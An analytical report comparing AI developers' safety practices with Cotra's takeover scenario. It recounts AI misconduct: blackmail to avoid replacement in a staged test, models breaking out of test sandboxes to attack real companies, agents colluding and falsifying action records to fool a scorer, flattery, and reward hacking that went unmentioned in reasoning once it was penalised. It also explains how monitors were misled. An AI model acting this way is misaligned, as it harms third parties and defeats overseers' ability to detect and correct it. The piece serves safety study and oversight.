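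Odd details can reveal to a model that it is in a simulation, so Google has also run tests in its real code. The tests in *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* gave a model ordinary programming jobs from the company's internal alignment research. Some of the jobs happened to allow tampering with a safeguard, such as the monitor that reads models' reasoning. The testers planted no weaknesses, and a model doing its job had no reason to touch the safeguard. This makes the test harder to recognize and similar to how Google actually uses its models.

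Google tested Gemini 4 Argon for sabotage before describing the model's safety in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Google's coverage of these risks had grown quickly, from the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which still called the company's approach to misalignment exploratory, to the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which spends about 30 pages on loss of control.

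A clean result is more reassuring when it comes from more runs. If a model commits no sabotage in n independent runs, the highest true rate reasonably consistent with that result is about 3/n, at which a clean record would still occur about 5% of the time. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could therefore be as high as 0.3%, or 300 acts of sabotage in 100,000 similar opportunities in real work. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real work, which is the assumption most in doubt.

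Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). They tested whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether the models could tell an evaluation from real deployment.

In later tests, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6 and was also much more likely to misrepresent its reasoning in its outputs. Claude Opus 4.7 did not seem to share these tendencies. The institute warned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and that models might recognize them as tests. If the models do so about equally often, the difference between them is still informative, though a low absolute rate would not be.

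A model that notices it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave better. A newsletter, *AI Control Roadmap*, quotes a finding that Gemini sometimes took undesired actions even after reasoning that its surroundings were contrived, and that this reasoning sometimes made such actions more likely. Gemini may have treated the situation as a game. Noticing a test can make a model look better or worse than it is, so a developer can't just assume that the true rate of undesired actions is higher than the measured one.

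### Honest procedure and secure computers

Cotra suggested training human raters to resist manipulation and having them reward honest procedure more than good results. There is little public evidence that any developer trains its raters this way, and common practice has partly moved in the other direction. Kutasov and colleagues say that companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning based on outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests. This builds skill efficiently, but it rewards a model for reaching the right result by cheating unless someone catches the cheating.

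The closest research proposal is probably MONA, by Sebastian Farquhar, David Lindner and Rohin Shah, which *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists among Google DeepMind's work. Under MONA, an overseer rewards each step the model takes based on whether it looks like a good idea. The model earns nothing extra if the step later makes a trick possible. Suppose a model can write an easy test for a program and then pass it. Ordinary training rewards the whole sequence, so the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the model gains nothing from making its later work easier, and the overseer has good reason to prefer a proper test.

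This removes the incentive for plans that people cannot follow, but it also gives up the useful ones, which may be why companies have been slow to adopt it. Google applies a weaker version of the idea by avoiding penalties for what a model writes in its reasoning, because a penalized model may learn to hide what it is doing.

Anthropic's advice training uses a little of the same idea, since it rewards good explanations as well as good choices. But AI systems, rather than people, increasingly judge what counts as good. When Kutasov and colleagues selected training examples with the scoring model that Anthropic then used, the results were worse than when they just removed every case of misconduct. They concluded that the scoring model was poor at judging proper behavior in these situations, a problem that better training for human raters would not have fixed.

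Cotra proposed using computer security to protect the training process from the model. She imagined that Alex could edit the record of its actions before the raters saw it, change the scores in the database, or bribe a Magma employee with good ideas that would earn the employee a promotion. Companies' security disclosures are mostly about outsiders stealing a model or attackers misusing it. Gemini 4 Argon's occasional attempts to game its grading show why a developer would also want to protect the grading.

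Developers now monitor their own models at work. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, which METR reviewed, described automatic monitoring of employees' use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and checks on proposed changes to the company's software. Much of the monitoring took place after the fact. Shlegeris's skeptical reader had thought this was the one precaution a careless company would tolerate. Google calls its version AI control and presents it as a second layer of protection in case alignment is imperfect. OpenAI similarly monitors internal tool use.

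Safety techniques have been poorly executed in places. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) attributed a series of incidents in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during tests partly to "a failure of operational security". A misconfigured test environment at an outside firm had given some of the models internet access. A contractor's mistake can thus cause a company to lose control of a model even if the company monitors its own network well.

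Leading developers also use AI systems to monitor, review and audit other AI systems' work. This resembles the checks and balances Cotra proposed, but similar models may share blind spots.

### Using AI for alignment research

Cotra's remaining measure was for a developer to train only models too weak to take control, and to use their advice to remove any danger left before training stronger ones. Companies have enthusiastically adopted the practice of using models' advice on safety.

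Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned each to reduce one fault in another model, such as deception, flattery or a willingness to break its rules. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the result on public benchmarks, and then tried again. The agents significantly reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the model's general ability. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

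Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to solve the same problems. The researchers' methods did worse than the agents' best ones, and starting the agents off with human ideas didn't help. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because a person can make far fewer attempts in eight hours, but making many attempts is one of the main advantages of automation, and a company would have it in practice too. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Claude looked for better ways to let weak models supervise the training of stronger ones, a problem OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on with human researchers.

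These faults are the easy part of the subject, because researchers can use a benchmark to check whether a method has worked. Chen and colleagues chose them for that reason, and warn that automating research people cannot judge well is dangerous because a flawed result might go unnoticed. Even for these faults, Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) reports in its headline that Claude tried to cheat 2.4% of the time.

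Judging the harder research may be a serious obstacle. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems sometimes write up their work so persuasively that an AI reviewer believes they have achieved something they have not. This occasionally happens even when the reviewer is told to look for the exact kind of cheating that occurred. A model might also hold back on alignment work while working hard on everything else. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a framework for testing whether training can prevent that.

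So far, automation has mostly sped up Magma's routine, in which agents take a known fault, try a remedy and test again. This is valuable for everyday safety and could free people to work on harder questions. It doesn't yet help with faults that appear only when a model could succeed in taking control, because no benchmark measures them.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in October 2025 and released in 2026, Cotra discussed the larger plan, which is to move much of AI's labor from making AI smarter to making it safe once AI automates AI research. Wiblin introduced this as the plan of every major AI company, and it is attributed to essentially all frontier developers in the account of her views. She was "fundamentally fairly optimistic" about attempting it. Societies have often used a new technology against the problems it created, as when the police acquired cars to chase criminals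 who had cars.

Cotra thought AI would be a much harder case because there might be so little time. The period between automated AI research and uncontrollably powerful systems could last a year or less. In that time, companies would have to redirect enormous amounts of AI labor to alignment, defenses against biological and cyber attacks, and better political decisions, while their rivals might be using their own to get ahead. No company had promised to redirect a particular share of that labor. Cotra wanted companies to report their best internal test results every three months, and how much of their code AI both writes and reviews, so that outsiders could tell when the period was beginning.

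Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, disputes that the company's plan is to have AI systems do alignment research. He compares such systems to new employees. He would like to hire people more competent than himself, and he would guard against hiring someone whose bad work looks good, but he says nobody would describe his safety plan as "hire people and have them do the work". Google DeepMind's published approach to misalignment relies on better oversight, robust training, monitoring and access controls. The company mentions automated research there mainly as a reason to expect that safety work could speed up along with everything else.

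One critic extended the comparison to a new employee who thinks 50 times faster than everyone else, comes in ten thousand copies, and takes over the hiring department, so that a single bad decision could fill the organization with more bad employees. Shah answered that human staff also flatter their bosses, prepare for interviews and exaggerate what they have done, and that if these were the only problems with AI researchers he would be far more optimistic. He did not think the good behavior of current models was much evidence against future scheming, because those models are still not very capable.

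Asked for his own plan, Shah said it might be to forecast capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. He accepts that at some point a method has to carry over from models that cannot take control to models that can, but he thinks the gap between those models is much smaller than the gap between Gemini 3 and superintelligence. His objection fairly corrects the account of what Google believes. But whether the company would in fact rely on AI researchers depends on whether its human researchers could keep up.

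Shah's approach and the one Cotra describes share a weakness, because neither requires the company to stop increasing capability until the alignment work is done. Google DeepMind researchers argued in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, which is the kind of argument Cotra's measure calls for. A developer that took the measure literally would train its next model only if it could make that argument again. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google says AI has automated parts of its research while people remain involved, so the company may still have time to decide what to do when the argument fails.

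### How much of this is still basic

The table judges each measure against the baseline of 2022, as far as the public evidence allows.

| Cotra's measure | Nearest practice on released models | Beyond basic and obvious by the standard of 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| A different training process | Anthropic teaches reasons and character within the usual recipe | Slightly; the recipe itself is the same |
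| Weak models help solve alignment | AI agents help with research, while companies keep building stronger models | Half of it; nobody has accepted the limit on capability |
| Training against takeover attempts | Anthropic trained two models on smaller temptations, then changed its approach | Barely |
| Reading model internals | Anthropic used it in auditing Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Yes, though as an aid to investigation |
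| Rewarding honest procedure | Google avoids penalizing written reasoning | No |
| Securing the lab's computers | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI monitor their own models | Yes, with serious lapses |
| Models checking one another | AI monitors and auditors | Yes, to a limited extent |

Anthropic is therefore doing more than Magma, and so are Google and OpenAI in some respects. Their tests for sabotage and hidden goals serve no purpose a customer would notice, and would make little sense at a company that had never taken the risk of AI takeover seriously.

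The standard of ordinary practice has also risen. Other developers have criticized xAI's safety record, yet its *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) reports that the company tested this cheap, fast model before release for "concerning propensities," potential for abuse, and dangerous knowledge. In 2022 such tests would have shown unusual concern, but in 2026 an average company in Magma's position would probably run them, train against any misbehavior it found, and ask an AI system to audit the result. By this later standard, only the work on model internals and perhaps the closest monitoring of internal use still look exceptional.

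Most of the new measures also help developers find and correct faults in models trained much as before. Cotra expected this to be inadequate for very powerful models, and some researchers still agree. *Returning to ARC* argues that monitoring and control methods will fail once people cannot recognize malicious behavior even when someone points it out. Since the methods all depend on human judgment, they may fail at about the same time, possibly before AI is broadly superhuman. Using several safeguards would then help less than it seems to. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of attempts would together miss only 0.1% if they failed independently, but 10% if they failed on the same attempts.

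A more hopeful view is that current methods have worked well enough to give developers time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current models to be pretty well aligned but is still very worried about later ones. Kutasov and colleagues admit that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. Neither position is naive in the ordinary sense. But a company that approves a stronger model every few months, using audits it knows cannot rule out catastrophe, is relying on the models being too weak to cause one.

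## What developers did when their models misbehaved

When an audit misses a fault, the developer learns of it from the model's later behavior. Cotra predicted that a naive developer would respond by penalizing the misbehavior it caught, and that a capable model would learn from the penalties to be patient and hide its misbehavior. Since 2025, models have misbehaved in products, in staged tests and on other people's computers, often enough to check both predictions.

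### Why a penalty might teach patience

In Cotra's story, Magma might catch Alex trying to gain power before it is strong enough to succeed, for instance by getting around the company's security. Magma's easiest response to this warning sign is to do what it usually does, which is to penalize the act and any similar ones it can find, then train Alex to turn down staged opportunities to misbehave. Cotra expected this to dramatically reduce the misbehavior that Magma can detect.

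Her worry was about the rest. Let g be the reward Alex gains from misbehavior that nobody notices, L the penalty if Magma catches it, and p the chance that Magma does. Misbehavior then pays on average if

(1 − p) × g > p × L, which is the same as p < g/(g + L).

With a gain of g = 1 and a penalty of L = 9, misbehavior benefits Alex on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 10%. If Magma raises the penalty to 99, the chance has to be below 1%. A larger penalty therefore prevents more misbehavior, but the remaining misbehavior is the kind Magma is least likely to notice, so Magma would see fewer warning signs and know less about Alex. Nobody could impose a penalty after a successful takeover, so no value of L would deter one.

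Training can have the same effect on a model that never weighs its chances, though the formula makes it sound as if Alex does. If a model sometimes cheats openly and sometimes quietly, and its developer penalizes only the open cheating, training weakens only the habit of cheating openly.

A developer can also remove the incentive to cheat by fixing badly designed tasks that reward it. This works even if no one would have noticed the cheating. So it matters a good deal whether a company only punishes bad behavior or also looks for what rewarded it.

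### GPT-4o's flattery

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people absurdly. It praised poor business ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. Users posted examples online. Within about four days of the update, OpenAI had changed the model's instructions and then restored the previous version.

OpenAI traced the problem to a reward it had added, based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This had weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. The company's pre-launch tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add such a test, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let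 behavior problems block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

OpenAI withdrew the reward that had taught its model to flatter, which was a better response than simply penalizing flattering answers. But this is weak evidence against the naive-safety-effort assumption, which already allows for hard work on faults that customers can see. Cotra had also described the cause. She expected a model trained on human approval to tell its judges white lies they want to hear, and OpenAI's users had approved of the flattery in the trial. People noticed this update because the flattery was so crude. A model only slightly more flattering than its predecessor might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

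### Blackmail in a staged test

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether the model would resort to blackmail. It gave the model the role of an assistant at an invented company, along with emails suggesting that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. Anthropic published the result in the model's system card, which included a detailed alignment assessment for the first time. A month later it reported that models from several other developers did much the same in a similar test.

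Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and in about 7% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. A model that had learned from penalties to behave well only when observed would produce this pattern. But a model that treats an obvious test as an exercise in good conduct might also produce it, and nobody has shown that penalties caused the difference.

Anthropic first responded by training its next models on cases resembling the test, which was close to Magma's response. It then looked for a cause and, about six months after Opus 4, adopted the training in ethical reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues described.

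An experiment from the same year suggests why the first response was inadequate. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research (2025) taught a model some ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used in production. The model learned to cheat on them, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its training, and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the experiment. After ordinary safety training with conversational prompts, the model behaved well in conversational tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

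A developer that had tested only conversations would have concluded that the problem was gone. The safety training may have failed to carry over to agentic work without the model hiding anything. The result is still much the same as if the model had hidden the problem, because the faults that remain are the ones the developer's tests don't cover.

### Break-ins during security tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the break-ins.

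OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth case, from January, which it found in August while collecting material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

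All four cases happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each exercise asked a model to break into a fictional target and find a piece of secret information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The models then behaved quite differently from one another:

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained to enter a security company's live database.
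- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. It copied user data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model entered an outsider's system but stopped when it realized that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up. A fault in the test software prevented this, and the model went on to enter other people's systems.

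At first Anthropic called these mostly operational failures. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and the company largely accepted that they believed it. In its fuller assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what it wrote. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, because they tended to explain away evidence that would have obliged them to stop, and for recklessness, because they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

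The evidence on Mythos 5 is the most detailed. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model chose its plan, adding signs that the target was real. In 88% of these replays, up from 11%, the model acknowledged that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the plan only when it read an unambiguous statement that the system was live, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

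Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, and no model worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond its exercise. This counts against the second half of Cotra's prediction, at least for these models. Years of training against bad behavior had not taught them to wait until they could misbehave undetected. A model that was waiting would be unlikely to spend hours attacking strangers' computers in a test its developer was recording.

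Two details are less reassuring. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when Anthropic told it that no operator would read the answer. Its written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors into treating everything as simulated. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Mythos 5 may not have intended to fool anyone, but a developer that penalized only what this monitor flagged would have left nearly all the harmful conduct unpenalized.

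### Anthropic's search for a cause

Anthropic's immediate changes concerned security. It paused the tests and moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation. It also built a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside partners now have to check that an exercise is solvable before running it, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.

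A monitor that blocks a model's actions can teach the model something only if it is connected to training. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks and built a version of the monitor for them, modified to avoid rewarding evasion. It did not explain the modification. Magma would have had no reason to make this change, because less detected misbehavior counts as progress under its naive program.

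Anthropic also suspected that flawed training tasks had taught its models to cheat, and it had been working on those tasks before the break-ins came to light. In February it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the tasks, though it could have kept the training and penalized the notes. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults. Some flawed tasks stayed in use because people sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic checks.

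To test its suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of the company's commercial models never did. This is good evidence that training on tasks that allow cheating can produce dangerous behavior, though Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning of Mythos 5 to any single cause.

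One decision by Anthropic probably made matters worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure instead of working around the obstacle. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic also had weak evidence that the tasks made a model lazy. It chose the version without them, and now calls this a mistake. In a later comparison, a model trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

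Anthropic made an ordinary product decision on incomplete evidence, with the safer training ready to use. The decision fits Cotra's account better than anything else the company did before these incidents or in response to them, because Anthropic chose the model users would like after its tests found nothing alarming. Anthropic says it will not accept such a compromise with more powerful models.

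It then tested newer models in simulations based on the incidents:

| Model | Did something severely harmful in a security exercise | Tried to get out of its test environment during other work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models are much better than Mythos 5, but in the security exercise they are no better than the older Opus 4.7. They did severe harm only in runs where they had described their surroundings as simulated. The surroundings were in fact simulated, so Anthropic cannot tell how the models would act if they mistook real surroundings for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic now runs the same tests as a standard part of its checks before release.

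### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises studying the attack. They were Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much larger event than Anthropic's four cases.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on security exercises on July 8 and meant to keep them apart. Some had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, they discovered the other agents and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their task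 and unethical but wanted to help their peers. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group.

The agents could easily produce the secret answers to their tasks, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. Many therefore worked on falsifying the record. At least 20% of those the investigators studied showed clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small successful falsifications.

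This incident comes closest to Cotra's prediction about concealment. The agents expected a penalty if the scorer saw them cheating, so they tried to hide the cheating instead of stopping. The scorer didn't make the check they expected, so the expectation alone was enough to prompt the attempt.

The agents fell well short of the model she feared in two respects. In the cases that METR and Redwood Research examined, they were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, not people. They also discussed their plans openly in written reasoning that anyone with access could read, and they showed no sign of trying to alter it. A model that had learned patience would have been more careful about what it wrote there.

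The investigation explains what the agents were trying to do that week better than how they came to be that way. It did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's planned remedies. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and paid nothing for the work, but it could remove any non-public information. The investigators reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, OpenAI published its own technical report on the attack and its response on the same day.

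OpenAI's known changes, such as isolation and wider monitoring, mostly limit what a model can do, and they leave its inclinations unchanged. They would have stopped or shortened this attack, and they avoid the problem Cotra described because they do not train the model on what the monitor catches. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The Decoder reported that METR had already called on companies, about a week after OpenAI's first disclosure, to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the worst ones.

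### Google's accidental penalty

None of these cases isolates the effect of a penalty, because the developers changed many things at once. An accident at Google, which the company described in its October 2026 safety account of Gemini 4 Argon, comes much closer. In a small training run, separate from any production model, Google mistakenly penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts, which are tricks that earn a good score without doing the task as intended.

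Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's full report. During the run, the model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%, but features of its finished solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model only by its reasoning would therefore have thought the penalty was working.

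Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start and 126 in a similar batch at the end. This is a rough reading of the 26%, which measures signs of shortcuts and not the shortcuts themselves. The model would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number it left out would have risen from 11 to 46. On these figures, the penalty made little difference to how many shortcuts the model mentioned, but it roughly quadrupled the number that a reader of its reasoning would miss.

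In a similar Google run, the process that scored the model no longer had access to its reasoning, and talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The decline was therefore probably due to the penalty rather than a general effect of longer training. OpenAI researchers had reported a similar result in March 2025 from an experiment that deliberately penalized such reasoning.

This is a small-scale example of the mechanism Cotra described. Training still rewarded the shortcuts but penalized reasoning that revealed them, so the model kept taking the shortcuts and stopped mentioning them. The model did not need to want to deceive anyone, because the scoring alone favored reasoning that left the shortcuts out.

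The run supports her claim about concealment more than her claim about patience. Nothing in it suggests that the model delayed a shortcut until it was safer, and cheating on a training task is very different from seizing power. The run also doesn't show that every penalty backfires. A penalty based on the finished solution might have reduced the shortcuts themselves, if the scorer could detect them.

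Dragan and Popa's account of Gemini 4 Argon presents the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy is evidence against the premise that developers make only naive safety efforts. When a model writes that it is about to cheat, the most obvious response is to penalize it for writing that, which quickly makes the model look better. Google gives up that improvement so that it can still notice misbehavior later. That choice makes sense only for a developer that worries about what a model might hide.

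Anthropic also tries hard to avoid training on its models' reasoning, but in the spring of 2026 it discovered that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. It traced the problem to several errors in its training software and added technical safeguards. Two of the most careful developers made this kind of mistake, and each found it by examining its own training.

The policy also protects less if a model can shape its reasoning without any penalty. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because a test for this did not yet exist.

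### Incidents that stay unreported

Developers chose to disclose most of what is known about these cases. Users exposed GPT-4o's flattery, but only Anthropic could have revealed its decision about the two versions of Mythos 5, and only Google knew about its training run. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but this does not ensure that the public learns the details. Companies also cannot disclose incidents they have not found. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic began the search that led to it only after OpenAI had published its own. METR documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies in a separate report, according to The Decoder.

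The companies that publish most will look worst, so the number of known incidents is a poor guide to which developer is least careful. The known cases also probably understate how often models conceal misbehavior. Suppose models misbehave openly ten times and secretly ten times, and developers discover nine of the open cases but only one of the secret ones. They may well conclude that their models rarely hide anything.

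Outside investigators can reduce this problem if they are free to search for cases the company has not found. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the four break-ins and has allowed its employees to share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

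## Outside grades and the gap between developers

Companies choose which of their failures to disclose, so outside comparisons are useful. The Future of Life Institute has published four sets of safety grades since 2024. The differences between companies matter because Cotra suspected that the least cautious developers could make her naive-safety-effort assumption "effectively accurate", however careful the others were.

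### Nine companies and seven reviewers

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). They used system cards, policies, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered, and sorted it all under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside reviewers, mostly university researchers, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domains to get each company's overall score.

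The domain closest to Cotra's assumption is "existential safety", which covers a company's strategy for preventing catastrophe, its monitoring and control of the models it uses internally, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. It makes up only a sixth of the overall score. If Anthropic raised its grade there from D+ to B+, its overall score would rise by about a third of a point.

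The table compares the results with those of the *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | D+ |
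| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | F |
| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

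The institute's two-page summary and every table in its full report give D+ as the highest grade in existential safety. On its web page for the index, the institute writes "No company exceeds C-", which is true but misleading because it suggests that a company got a C−. The full report's prose also gives OpenAI an overall C+, although its score of 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 needed.

The average score of the top three companies rose from 1.67 in 2024 to 2.35 in December 2025 and then stayed about the same. Their existential-safety grades improved less. Only OpenAI has clearly gained since 2024, rising from D− to D+. Anthropic fell from D+ in 2024 to D in December 2025, then returned to D+. Google DeepMind has a D, as it did in 2024.

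Small changes in score between editions mean little, because the indicators and the panel have also changed. The 2024 edition used 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and the institute used 35 in December 2025. It has since added two, on safety incidents and military use, so a company's overall score can now fall because of a defense contract that has nothing to do with takeover. DeepSeek's score fell by more than half in seven months, yet the company had published so little to begin with that it is hard to think of what it could have stopped doing.

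### How far to trust the grades

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and its grading design slightly reflects this. Companies score higher on one indicator for answering the institute's survey, and on another for endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. But these are two of the ten indicators in one domain, so with equal weights they would determine about 3% of the overall score.

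The choice of reviewers matters more. Stuart Russell signed the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause, David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and Sneha Revanur runs a group that advocates regulation. Reviewers could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one severe reviewer pulled an average down.

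The reviewers' standards also differ from Cotra's. One reviewer rejected interpretability as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Cotra listed reading a model's internals among the measures that would go beyond a naive effort. A company could therefore get little credit from this reviewer for work that Cotra would count in its favor. The D+ grades show that the panel thought the leaders' efforts were inadequate, but not that it thought they took only basic and obvious steps.

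Absolute standards make it even harder to tell from the grades whether a company has improved. In December 2025 Russell asked companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control was one in a hundred million, as regulators require of nuclear reactors. A company could improve its precautions every year for a decade without coming near that standard. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ in risk assessment between December and July, although Anthropic, at least, had begun examining its models' internals more closely and reviewing a model before employees used it widely. The reviewers may reasonably have expected more from both companies because their models had become much more dangerous.

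The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. In 2026, xAI (now called SpaceXAI, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*) left the survey unanswered for the first time, and its score fell by more than 40%. Some of that fall may be due to the missing answers. The evidence also predates the public disclosure of the summer's break-ins and Anthropic's delay of its training run, so the grades leave out some of the year's worst conduct and some of its most cautious.

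The reviewers' specific criticisms are more useful than the letter grades. No company had run controlled trials of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". That is a serious gap for anyone worried about AI takeover.

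### Ratings that test the models

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only the companies' written safety frameworks. It scores them on 65 criteria from 0% to 100%, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. These scores agree fairly well with the Future of Life Institute's index, but the index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its domains, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

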